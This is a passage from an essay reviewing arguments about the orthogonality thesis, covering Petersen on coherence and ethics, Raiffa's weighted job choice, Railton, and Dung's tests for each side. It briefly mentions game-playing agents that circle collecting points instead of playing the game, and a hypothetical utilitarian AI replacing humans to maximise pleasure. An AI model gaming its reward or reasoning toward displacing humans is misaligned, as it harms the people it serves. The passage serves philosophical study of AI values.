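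Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. An AI that plans ahead has to fit its plans to those of its future selves and copies, which will continue its projects. He thinks it will likewise see itself as continuing the projects of its designers, whose goals are connected to other people's. An AI that forms its goals by reconciling everyone's is doing something close to ethical reasoning. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and accepts that the argument may fail for an AI whose goal is simple enough to program directly.

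The step from future selves back to designers is the weakest. People who understand that natural selection favoured leaving more descendants don't feel incoherent when they use contraception. An AI could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their reasons.

In a later paper, Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes his earlier argument as cold comfort. He now calls coherence the "umpire" between an agent's beliefs and aims, but adds that no agent could seek coherence alone, because it must have aims to reconcile. His example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines him scoring them like this:

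| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61. If they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. Petersen thinks one set of weights can be better for Raiffa than another, because there is a fact about what would make him happy. If so, thinking harder may help Raiffa find the right weights, but that fact is what makes them right.

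### Do minds need particular values in order to think?

A different challenge is that a mind can't become intelligent without acquiring certain values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. Organisms evolved perception, learning and reasoning to survive, and what they learn depends on what they need. This is a good reason to think a learner needs some values to direct its attention. But foxes and rabbits need and learn different things, so it doesn't follow that all learners need the same values, or moral ones.

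Dung discusses a more specific version by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths, who lack moral feeling, also have other cognitive deficits. If he is right, a highly capable AI without moral sensitivity would be possible but unusual.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. Whether an AI would be motivated by those values then seems to depend on whether it is a "genuine moral agent", which we would still need to establish. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes the opposite view, that intelligence means optimising within a given goal, while asking whether the goal deserves to be optimised takes wisdom, a separate property.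 Adding a wise component to a machine would still require some standard for its judgements.

The forum post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that any agent pursuing a goal has to rank the steps along the way, and that something like moral reasoning may develop from this ranking. But it accepts that the final goal can stay fixed, so its claim is more cautious than its title suggests.

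### What each side would have to show

Dung says that critics of orthogonality need to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain final goals. Results from reinforcement learning mostly count against them. Researchers can train a system to pursue almost any reward that isn't too rare, including rewards that make no sense. Some game-playing agents go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether researchers could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities with just any reward. Finding that general ability appeared only in systems with a certain kind of goal would be evidence for the critics.

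Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have shown that it is hard to deny that an advanced AI could have bad goals. To predict that it will, they would also need evidence about which goals training tends to produce, and the thesis provides none.

Realists who expect a search to discover its own goal need three claims to be true together: that something is objectively worth aiming at, that the search would discover it, and that discovering it would motivate pursuing it. Someone who is 80% confident of the first, 80% confident of the second given the first, and 80% confident of the third given both should be only about 51% confident of all three.

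This would make AI safe only if the true morality is good for people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that a powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that can feel more pleasure. A Kantian AI would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them, but might not care whether they flourish.
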